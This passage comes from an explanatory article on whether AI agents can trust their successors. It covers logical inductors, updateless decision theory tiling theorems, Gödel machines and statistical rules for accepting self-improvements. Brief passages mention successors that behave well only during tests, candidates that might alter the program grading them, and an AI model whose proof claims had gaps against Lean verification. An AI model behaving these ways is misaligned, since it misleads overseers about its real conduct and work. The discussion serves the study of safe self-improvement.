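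If P also learns Q's forecasts of what the farm's program will output, P's prices for sentences such as "Q gives 'rain' a probability of about 0.8" will be close to 0 or 1, so a rule can pick out the cases in which Q's probability is about 0.8. P's average probability for "rain" in those cases approaches the fraction in which the program outputs "rain", whether that is 80% or only half. P therefore learns to use Q's forecasts according to how they have turned out, and the fact that Q is an inductor makes no difference. This falls short of full trust, because P could match the average while being too high in some cases and too low in others, provided no efficient rule could tell them apart.

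Garrabrant and colleagues compare an inductor's learning to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a brilliant mathematician who often gave no rigorous proofs. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he begins to trust the later ones, even when their proofs are far too long for him to check. The comparison is encouraging for a predecessor with a smarter successor, but the theorem it illustrates covers only provable claims generated by an efficient algorithm. An improved successor will make mistakes, and its opinions may take so long to compute that P's traders can't use them unless someone supplies them.

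When feedback is slow, even a sensible reasoner can have a terrible record. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block depends on its own very distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A reasoner that can't work out these digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. But if the block of a million comes out true, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and the reasoner seems to have been far too cautious. If the next block comes out false, it seems to have been far too confident. P could easily reject a good successor because of such a record, or accept a bad one that happened to guess right about the largest block.

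There is no record on undecidable sentences. Demski saw no reason for one inductor to regard another's reasoning about them as virtuous, even if the other had thought for much longer. The criterion requires an inductor's probability for such a sentence to settle strictly between 0 and 1, but it doesn't determine the value. P might settle on 0.3 for "PA is consistent" while Q settles on 0.7. No theorem will ever make shares in this sentence certain to pay or certain to be worthless, so no trader can profit from the difference, and nothing pushes either inductor towards the other's probability.

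Some of the things a predecessor most wants to know about a successor may be undecidable. "This program will never erase its records" can be true even if no proof of it exists. Whether the program will erase them before a given deadline is decidable, because someone can run it until then and check. Given an efficiently generated list of programs that never halt, an inductor comes to assign almost no probability to the nth program halting within g(n) steps, for any computable function g. P and Q would therefore come to agree that the records are safe for the next billion steps, or for any other period that a program can specify, but they could still disagree forever about whether the records will always be safe.

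## Agents with no wish to modify themselves

A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so it never has to decide whether to change its successor. An agent that acts does have to decide this, and it can show trust by leaving its successor unchanged. Demski and colleagues define trust this way, relative to a stated set of modifications.

The successor may be the same agent at a later time. Demski and colleagues use the term "agent-moment" for an agent at the time of a single decision. A property tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, even when some available modifications would remove the property. For instance, expected utility maximisation tiles if a maximiser that could change how its later self chooses would see no advantage in doing so.

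### Why the environment must be fair

Expected utility maximisation can't tile in every environment. If a neighbour who can read the farm agent's code offers it a large reward to stop being a maximiser, the agent will accept. Tiling theorems therefore need a fairness assumption, which requires that an agent's success depend on what it does and not on how it decides. Demski and colleagues explain that punishing agents for walking east is fair by this standard, since any agent can walk in another direction, but punishing them for being written in C++ is not.

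The assumption excludes some ordinary situations. For example, a lender might refuse to deal with any program it could not understand, which would give a complicated agent a reason to simplify itself even if its behaviour stayed the same.

### An attempt with two distributions

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post from 2018, describes an agent that chooses an action at each step, together with the program that will choose at the next step. The agent's probabilities can also change between steps, as an inductor's do. Let P be its distribution now, Q its distribution at the next step, and U its utility. The post asks whether an expected utility maximiser would ever strictly prefer to hand over to a program that chooses in some other way. Its argument that it would not relies on four assumptions:

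- **Abstract and concrete estimates agree.** If the agent is going to take action 4, its expected utility for "I take whatever action I choose" equals its expected utility for action 4.
- **The environment is fair.** Learning that a maximiser chose an action is no worse news than learning that some other program chose the same action and the same successor.
- **Strategy stealing works.** The agent can compute what a rival program would do next, and can do the same thing itself.
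- **The agent has conditional future-trust.** If C states which action the agent takes, then, roughly, E_P[U | C] = E_P[E_Q[U] | C].

Causal decision theory violates the assumption about estimates. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it picks the side of a coin that a perfect predictor did not predict. If the agent evaluates each side by its effects, it may expect 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails, yet expect 0 from "whichever side I pick", because the predictor is always right.

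The post's example of why strategy stealing matters is an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". The agent half remembers the steps, and another program knows them perfectly. If the agent can work out the program's next step, it can copy that step and remain a maximiser. Otherwise, it may do better to hand control to the program, even though the environment is fair.

Conditional future-trust looks like the expectation identity with a condition added, but it is false in general, as the post acknowledges. On the hay farm, P's probability of rain given rain is 1. Given rain, there is a 0.75 chance that the barometer is falling, when Q(rain) is 0.75, and a 0.25 chance that it is steady, when Q(rain) is about 0.17. P's expectation of Q(rain), given rain, is therefore about 0.60 rather than 1, because Q is not conditioned on rain. To avoid this, the post requires Q to give C probability 1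 exactly when C is true.

Now suppose that the agent strictly prefers to hand over to a rival program, B, rather than to another maximiser. The post derives a contradiction roughly as follows:

1. The agent computes B's next action, so a maximiser at the next step could take that action too.
2. The maximiser will take the action with the highest expected utility under Q, so its choice will be at least as good under Q as B's action.
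3. Since abstract and concrete estimates agree, the same comparison holds for "whatever the maximiser does". The present agent doesn't need to know which action that will be.
4. Since the environment is fair, taking B's action is as good as being B.
5. Under Q, handing over to the maximiser is therefore at least as good as handing over to B.
6. By conditional future-trust, it is at least as good under P too, which contradicts the supposition.

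Without the last step, the agent would know only that its later self will approve of maximising. A person may know that they will approve of jumping off a roof once Christensen's drug takes effect, but that gives them no reason to plan a jump now. The argument shows how trust in a successor's beliefs can lead to trust in its decisions, but it assumes that the agent already trusts those beliefs.

The argument fails if the agent explores by sometimes taking a random action to find out what happens. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the others are worth 0. A maximiser that explores 1% of the time is worth 9.9, while a rival that always takes the best action is worth 10. Step 2 is then false, and the agent would rather hand over to the rival.

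But an agent that never explores may have absurd beliefs about the actions it doesn't take. As in the earlier case of an agent that is certain to refuse a gamble, nothing constrains its expectations conditional on an action with probability 0. A logical inductor's guarantees cover an action only if the action's probabilities sum to infinity over all steps. Exploring with probability 1/n on step n is enough. The proof therefore needs an agent that never explores but still has the sensible conditional beliefs that exploration would provide.

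A commenter objected that conditional future-trust requires Q to be certain of C whenever C is true, but an inductor never gives probability 1 to a true undecidable sentence, even in the limit. The author replied that C is always a statement about which action the agent takes, which a computation settles. The commenter pointed out that the answer must be available at the next step, not just eventually, and the author agreed that this was the assumption.

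The reply deals with the objection for the proof, since an agent can usually observe what it has just done. It doesn't extend the assumption to facts that the next agent will still be unsure of. Later in the discussion, the author wrote that they had become less confident of conditional future-trust, though they had not yet worked out where it fails.

Even for observable actions, the proof needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The author hoped that the errors would not build up over a long chain, because each agent looks only one step ahead, but did not prove this. The author also did not determine whether such agents would ever press the button in the procrastination problem.

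### Judging every decision by the original distribution

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered beforehand that it might face its present situation. It still evaluates actions using its prior distribution P after making observations.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

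An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because by then paying is a pure loss. Before the toss, it would have wanted to modify itself into an agent that pays, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays without needing to modify itself. Demski and colleagues compare it to a utilitarian who cares about all its possible selves and gives up $10 in one world for a larger gain in another.

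Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. After observing o, it picks the action a with the highest E_P[U | I do a on observing o]. His second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, which lists an action for every possible observation. The agent's memories count as part of what it observes.

A two-button game shows why Dai changed the rule. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise.

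The announcement makes the observations in the two rounds different, so UDT 1.0 chooses for each round separately. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to pressing red in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Pressing red has an expected value of 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and pressing green only 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it presses red both times and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and chooses the $10 policy of pressing green both times.

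### Two simple theorems

To state their theorems, Demski and colleagues treat a self-modifying action as one that forces the agent's policy to contain certain entries. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has an "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without it. We find it by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writing the forced entries directly into the policy.

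By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, provided that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. This is because a self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which UDT 1.1 could choose instead.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation chooses everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a decision it will make later. A powerful agent couldn't plan at the start how to respond to every possible observation. *Seeking Collaborators* raises a similar problem for tiling results that use reflective oracles, since agents with these oracles can look ahead to the output of any computation, including a successor's.

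UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it has reason to modify itself in the button game. If it could press green now and force itself to press green in the other round, it would expect $10, compared with $4.50 from pressing red. Theorem 2 therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which requires that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's actions, evaluated separately, is at least as good as what the agent actually does. This rules out the button game, where pressing green twice is the best policy but green has a lower expected payoff than red under P in each round.

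With this assumption and the fairness assumption from Theorem 1, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The effective version of its policy contains no self-modifying actions and is just as good overall, so by Policy Coordination each of its actions is at least as good as the original policy's. Demski and colleagues criticise the result because the agent trusts itself on the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, rather than by reasoning about how it decides.

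### The chain of inequalities in Theorem 3

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from assumptions that give the agent more to reason about. Suppose the farm agent must decide tonight whether to oil the mower, and tomorrow whether to cut the hay. Its expected utilities under P are:

| | Cut tomorrow | Wait tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Oil the mower tonight | 70 | 15 |
| Leave the mower tonight | 50 | 20 |

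Tonight it could also take a self-modifying action, m, which oils the mower and forces its later self to wait. The theorem's first assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that any such action changes exactly one other entry in the policy and can't force a further self-modification. The proof then compares m with the agent's ordinary actions:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as oiling the mower and waiting tomorrow without any modification, which is 15.
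2. If the agent is going to wait tomorrow, its best ordinary action tonight is to leave the mower, which is worth 20. This can't be less than the value in step 1, because oiling was one of the options.
3. If we let tomorrow's action vary too, the best pair is to oil and then cut, which is worth 70.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can do at least this well tonight if it supposes only that tomorrow's action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair". An argmax is the option that gives the highest value.
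5. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that UDT 1.0, choosing tomorrow's action separately, will pick the one from the best pair. We can therefore replace the supposition with "whichever one UDT 1.0 picks".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, so we can drop the supposition. The best ordinary action tonight is worth at least 70.

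In symbols, let a be any ordinary action tonight and a′ any action tomorrow. Let best′ stand for the description in step 4 and UDT′ for the one in step 5. The chain is:

E_P[U | m]
= E_P[U | oil, wait]
≤ max over a of E_P[U | a, wait]
≤ max over a and a′ of E_P[U | a, a′]
≤ max over a of E_P[U | a, best′]
= max over a of E_P[U | a, UDT′]
= max over a of E_P[U | a].

So m is no better than the best ordinary action. A modification that oiled the mower and forced the agent to cut would be worth 70, which is no more than the agent expects from just oiling the mower.

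Action Coordination still rules out the button game, where the best pair is green and green but UDT 1.0 picks red. It does allow some dependence between choices. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues include as an appendix, required that learning one choice never change which action was best for another. The mower example violates that requirement, since oiling the mower is best before cutting but leaving it alone is best before waiting.

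The theorem is compatible with the Vingean principle because the agent needs to know only its later self's decision rule, not the resulting action. But Limited Self-Modification excludes most real upgrades, which would change many choices at once. Demski and colleagues think they can weaken this restriction considerably, though not remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have observed all the consequences.

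### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Demski and colleagues' main criticism of their own theorem concerns Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to give "whichever action belongs to the best pair" an expected utility at least as high as the best pair's actual value. Knowing in the abstract that an argmax achieves the highest value isn't enough. So the agent must know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is.

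An agent with limited computing power can easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose the farm agent hasn't finished its calculations and gives a probability of 0.1 to tomorrow's calculation favouring waiting. Suppose also that, even given that result, it now expects only 15 from oiling the mower and then waiting. It then expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 15 = 64.5 from oiling the mower and leaving tomorrow's choice open. It would do better to force itself to cut, which is worth 70.

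The agent might instead take the later calculation as evidence. If the calculation would favour waiting only when waiting was worth at least 70, the agent would lose nothing by leaving the choice open. So whether the agent modifies itself depends on whether it thinks its later calculations will be better than its present estimates. This is very close to the condition called Value, under which P expects at least as much from Q's choice as from any option P could name now. Dorst and colleagues worked out which pairs of distributions satisfy Value, whereas Theorem 3 assumes a similar condition.

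### One distribution throughout

All three theorems use a single distribution, P, to evaluate every decision. They therefore establish trust between decisions, but not between a distribution and an improved one. When the UDT agent makes a later decision, it evaluates its options with P again instead of replacing P with a better distribution, Q.

An agent with a fixed prior can still use new evidence. A UDT agent cuts if the barometer is steady and waits if it is falling, because that policy is worth 53 under P. An agent that conditioned on the reading would do the same.

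An agent that uses UDT 1.1 may reject a successor with a better method of reasoning. Suppose P treats ten dry days as a strong sign of an eleventh, and a proposed successor, Q, doesn't. The agent already follows the policy that P rates highest, so Q's policy can't do better by P's estimate. If Q would sometimes make choices that P rates lower, the agent will reject Q. The agent also won't correct P's mistake on its own unless P already counts some possible weather records as evidence against the pattern.

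The theorems apply equally to agents with terrible priors. An agent that is certain a broken barometer works still satisfies Theorem 1 and sees no reason to modify itself. LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The proposals collected there would let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

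The 2018 post involves two distributions, P and Q, but assumes that P trusts Q. The 2025 theorems don't need that assumption because they don't involve Q. Neither shows which improved distributions P should trust.

### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

The question is harder to avoid when P belongs to an agent with limited computing power. An early logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. If a UDT agent used them as its prior, it would keep every commitment that looked best according to those arbitrary probabilities, however much it later deduced.

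Demski and colleagues want such an agent to treat the results of its thinking much as UDT treats ordinary evidence. They illustrate this with another version of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega uses a biased coin, with every possible bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts.

Suppose first that, when the final toss lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads given the practice tosses. A policy of paying after seeing them gains 100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h on average. This is positive if h is below 10/11, so a UDT agent should pay in that case and refuse if h is above 10/11.

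If every bias is initially equally likely, the probability of another head after n heads in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads this is 10/11, so paying and refusing are equally good. After ten it is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. The agent behaves as if it had updated on the practice tosses, although it still evaluates its policy with the original prior.

Suppose instead that Omega considers everything the agent might have seen, and gives it the $100 with a probability equal to its overall probability of paying. Let e be one possible series of practice tosses. If the agent plans to pay after seeing e, it increases its expected reward by 100 × 0.5 × P(e), because the prior probability of tails is 0.5. The expected cost is at most 10 × P(e). The agent should therefore pay no matter what it has seen, even after a thousand heads in a row.

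So UDT uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues generalise this by dividing an agent's expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation. If the agent's choice in one branch barely affects how likely the branches are, or how well it does in the others, UDT makes the same choice as an agent that had updated on the observation. What the farm agent does when the barometer is falling doesn't affect its results when the barometer is steady, so it can consider the two cases separately.

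If thinking worked in the same way, a poor prior would do much less harm. A UDT agent that had calculated a digit of π would act on the answer unless it had a good reason not to. But this requires a prior that anticipates the value of the agent's later calculations. If P gives no weight to what the agent will work out, the agent will judge a policy that uses those results to be no better than one that ignores them. Demski and colleagues say they don't yet know how to guarantee a suitable prior, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

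### Bayesian Logical Induction

Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as its observation, so that a policy would choose an action for every possible list.

Logical induction makes this difficult. Each day, an inductor assigns meaningful probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all of tomorrow's probabilities would be far longer than any of these, so the inductor can't usefully predict its next observation.

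Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. His construction, Bayesian Logical Induction, divides each day's sentences into small and large ones. In the standard algorithm, the small sentences are those that some trader buys or sells that day. We can assign the large ones any probabilities without violating the logical induction criterion.

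Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor that already obeys the basic rules of probability each day. Let P be the modified inductor's distribution today, let Q be the original inductor's price list on a later day, and let ρ be one list that Q might turn out to be. The modified inductor keeps the original prices for small sentences, rounded so that there are only finitely many possible lists. For large sentences, Eisenstat requires that

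P(A | Q = ρ) = ρ(A).

This is Reflection. If P supposes two different future lists, it adopts the later one. He also requires P to satisfy the expectation identity for tomorrow's list.

Each day's change of belief is then ordinary conditioning. The agent learns that today's price list is ρ and adopts the probabilities it already had conditional on that. Eisenstat's construction thus gives P a proposition to condition on, which P might have lacked in the earlier discussion of Reflection, where the successor had only thought for longer.

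Eisenstat imposes Reflection rather than deriving it from evidence that the later prices are better. The theorems about logical inductors give reason to think the prices improve, but they concern a single inductor's own future. The construction therefore gives P no reason to trust a different inductor or a successor that uses another method.

The conditions also allow P to give probability 0 to any change between today's list and tomorrow's. Demski and colleagues call this solution unsatisfying, particularly because the inductor's small beliefs probably allow for changes. They conclude that the large sentences need further constraints.

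Demski and colleagues suggest two constraints for adapting UDT to this setting. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, even when the agent's calculations are incomplete. The second, proposed by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its instances, including those too large for any trader to consider. The agent could then apply what it knows about actions in general to a specific action in a specific state of belief. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these constraints would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved it. Soto and Demski had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it wasn't very good, and they didn't produce a tiling theorem.

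### Work since the 2025 theorems

Few people work on tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators*, written in late 2024, Demski said he knew of nobody else who had worked on it in the past and still did. He reported that Eisenstat had a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Demski himself had lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because he thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

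According to the *Understanding Trust project update*, Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov joined Demski's project in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Hsia and Rapoport co-wrote the paper containing the three theorems, and the group kept meeting weekly afterwards. Demski describes his later paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement.

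*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed document from 2026, attempts to weaken the assumption that Demski and colleagues criticised. It first allows the agent to underestimate its later choice by up to ε. The chain of inequalities then implies that a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. In the mower example, the agent underestimated its later choice by 5.5, and forcing itself to cut looked better by the same amount.

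The document then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, using a theory of learning by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. Under further assumptions, the agent's average error shrinks to zero, and so does the average advantage it sees in modifying itself. The average can shrink even if rare large errors still occur, so this result would offer little protection against a large error at an irreversible handover.

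One version of the result requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but with decreasing frequency. The 2018 proof fails if the agent explores, because it requires the agent to take the best action every time. This version allows exploration because it concerns a long-run average, which increasingly rare exploration doesn't affect. If the environment is fair, the agent can learn what a modification is worth without modifying itself, by taking the harmless double and the forced action as two ordinary choices.

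Even if the proofs are correct, they cover only decisions that the agent evaluates with the same set of prices. The document lists the case where the successor has its own inductor as an open question. The key step would then have to compare two systems of prices, so the problem of trusting a different distribution remains.

Demski's research has moved towards that problem. According to his page for MATS, he is now a research scientist at AFFINE. He has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and is studying agents that do update, to model something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. To study when human intellectual progress should trust AI progress, he represents each as a logical inductor.

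In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes working with Anson Berns to translate Dorst and colleagues' deference results into the setting of logical inductors. They then test specific proposals against the resulting criterion, with Demski focusing on positive results and Berns on negative ones. They did most of the work with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, and had it check proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

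Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal theorem statements. He had already found several large gaps between the AI's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. He released the notes with a warning to interpret them cautiously, and planned to publish a version he had checked and written himself.

He also lists gaps that would remain even if all the proofs were correct. The approach doesn't account for updatelessness or for self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast that saves or ruins a bank. Its agents also "two-box" in Newcomb's problem, meaning they take both the small visible sum and the box the predictor may have left empty. They therefore fail the same test of self-trust as causal decision theory.

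## Accepting a successor on test results

People who build self-improving systems usually run the successor and its predecessor on the same tasks and prefer the one that scores higher. They seldom prove anything about the successor or compare its probabilities with the predecessor's.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

The Gödel machine, one of the designs that the Löbian obstacle affects, rewrites its code when it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful, a standard that test scores later replaced. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program whose initial code includes axioms about its hardware, its own code and its utility function. Part of the code searches systematically for proofs. A rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

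A rewrite counts as useful only if making it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search for other rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, because the machine has proved that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is true, but a person might still find, by trying it, a rewrite that is useful but can't be proved so.

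In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up on proof because, they argue, nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to a real AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might improve a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the underlying language model's training. Their system instead tries changes out and measures the results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each of 80 iterations, the DGM picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to produce a new agent. The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents attempt 200 tasks.

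A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Its score affects how often the DGM picks it as a parent, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked. The line leading to one of the best agents included two drops in performance, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at the first drop.

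On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran one version in which the original agent made all the changes and another without an archive, and both did worse. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never been tested on, and the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. So at least some of the improvement carried over to tests that had not guided the search.

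The Polyglot results also show why high scores call for caution. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both. With only 50 tasks, the seven-point gap could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if the search had favoured agents that happened to suit those tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' key assumption is that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, since modifying its own code is a coding task. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on an agent's own score. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system guides its search with a measure based on clades, where a clade is an agent and its descendants.

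### How large a lead is enough

Suppose the hay farm has records of 1,000 days that nobody used to build either the old agent, P, or the proposed successor, Q. The days must be independent, so they can't be a run of days with similar weather. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for each day, and we subtract P's score from Q's, so every difference lies between −1 and 1.

Let D be the average difference over the 1,000 days, and let μ be the average we would find over an unlimited supply of such days. Q is better, on this measure, if μ is above zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that luck has inflated D by t or more. For n days, it states that

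Pr(D − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2).

If we are willing to accept a successor that is no better 5% of the time, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(2 ln(20)/1000) ≈ 0.077.

The farm should therefore accept Q only if it leads by at least 0.077.

Now suppose the farm tests 100 candidates and wants to accept the one with the highest score. If none of them is an improvement and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will very probably pass. To keep the total risk at 5%, we allow each candidate a risk of only 0.05/100. The required lead becomes

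t = √(2 ln(2000)/1000) ≈ 0.123.

A successor with a lead of 0.1 would pass if it were the only candidate, but not if it were the best of 100.

The 5% is the chance that a useless candidate passes, but the chance that a passing candidate is useless can be much higher. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 proposed successors are improvements, and the farm tests each one separately at the 5% level. Even if all 100 pass, up to 495 of the other 9,900 may pass too, so only about one in six accepted successors would be an improvement. To judge a particular result, P still needs an estimate of how often the process that produced Q yields an improvement.

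The rule also requires a lot of testing. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula which implies that the farm would need about 60,000 days to be 95% sure of accepting a successor whose true lead was 0.02. More specialised tests can need fewer days. If the agents either pass or fail each day, we can ignore the days on which they do equally well. Suppose they differ on 100 of the 1,000 days, and Q wins 60 of those. Its lead is only 0.02, but an agent no better than P would win 60 or more with a probability of at most about 0.028, which is low enough to accept a single candidate. The best of 100 candidates would need to win 67 of the days on which it and P differed.

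Wu and colleagues extend the approach to a chain of successors by limiting the total risk of error across the whole chain. For instance, the farm could allow a risk of 0.05/(1 × 2) on the first test, 0.05/(2 × 3) on the second, 0.05/(3 × 4) on the third, and so on. These risks add up to no more than 0.05 however long the chain becomes, but each test must be stricter than the last. With 1,000 fresh cases per test, the required lead rises from about 0.086 on the first test to 0.156 on the hundredth.

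### Using the same tests again

Few developers can get fresh test cases for every candidate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes wrong when developers reuse a test set. Picking the best of several candidates favours the lucky ones, and running many tests makes a lucky result more likely. With reuse, whoever designs the next candidate has also seen the earlier scores, so the candidate may suit those particular cases. The usual correction for the number of tests does not fix this, because it assumes that nobody used the test cases to design the candidate.

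Under their solution, REUSE, the designer learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted, and never sees the scores. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and there are finitely many possible lists. Suppose there are 8 candidates per round and exactly one promotion in the first two rounds. Any of the 8 candidates in either round could have been promoted, so there are 16 possible histories. Each history could lead to 8 new candidates, so REUSE accounts for 128 possible comparisons in the third round, although it will make only 8 of them. If the test set is representative, the chance of ever promoting a candidate that isn't an improvement stays below a chosen limit.

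Sun and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on a forest-cover classification task. In each of 30 runs, a small language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, with 2,000 test cases per run. The researchers used a separate set of 50,000 cases, which none of the rules used, to check which promotions were real improvements. A rule that always promoted the highest scorer, provided it beat the current system, made 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of its total. A rule modelled on the DGM made 34, and REUSE made none.

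But promoting the highest scorer improved accuracy by 7.04 percentage points over the whole run, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. False promotions did little lasting damage on this task, presumably because most were small and later changes made up for them.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports an experiment on question-answering and programming benchmarks in which a system could change the prompts, tools and other code around a fixed language model. When the system accepted any change that raised its score, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes made it worse, and at its worst point it had fallen about 5 percentage points below an earlier peak. With the paper's statistical rule for accepting changes, these figures fell to 2.78% and about 0.05 points.

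Their rule limits the expected proportion of bad changes among those accepted, so it still allows some. That may be reasonable when developers can undo a bad change, but not when a single corrupted successor could take control permanently. The rule can also tolerate small losses that add up over many steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, a chain that loses 0.01 at each of 50 steps loses 0.5 in total. The guarantee also requires the designers to set a correct upper limit on how much reuse can inflate the scores.

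### What a good score leaves out

All these calculations concern average performance on cases like those in the test. If the farm's records come from wet years and the climate becomes drier, a successor that is better in wet years may do worse than its predecessor. The test average may also miss rare disasters. If Q makes a ruinous mistake on one day in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 test days will include none.

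The choice of score matters too. A successor that leads on squared error may not lead on every proper scoring rule, and P would need it to lead on all of them in order to delegate every decision. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety, selecting for high scores over many generations could steadily move a system's behaviour away from what people intended.

Some successors could recognise that they are being tested. If Q behaves well only during tests, more tests will make its record look better without revealing anything about how it will behave afterwards. Wu and colleagues also assume that a candidate can't alter the program that marks it or see the test cases in advance. They call this program and its records a protected verification layer, and say that any change to it needs a separate justification.

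A successor can also influence the facts it forecasts. In the earlier bank example, where the bank's survival depends on the forecast, predicting survival and predicting collapse would both earn a perfect score. In the hay example, where Q's own forecast causes or prevents the glut, Q can't get a squared error below 0.25, the error it gets by answering exactly one half. A poor score on such questions therefore doesn't mean Q is a bad reasoner.

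Finally, many forecasts can't be scored because nobody learns the answer, or learns it too late. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an example in which the delay grows exponentially. If the answer to question n takes about eⁿ steps to arrive, after a million steps we know only the first 13 answers. Two forecasters could agree on all 13 and disagree on every later question, and their records wouldn't help us choose between them.

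### When a successor can become almost anything

A successor may change the kinds of answers it can give, as well as which answers it gives. This can make past performance a less reliable guide to future performance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that learns a rule for sorting cases into two groups and can expand the set of rules it considers.

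The VC dimension of a family of rules measures its capacity. It is the largest number of cases for which, however they are labelled, some rule in the family matches all the labels. Suppose each case is a point on a line, and a rule labels it according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign once, so these rules can match any labels on two points but not on three. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so an agent using degree 999 can fit any labels on 1,000 points. It would get a perfect score even if the labels came from coin tosses, and its rule would then be useless for predicting the next label.

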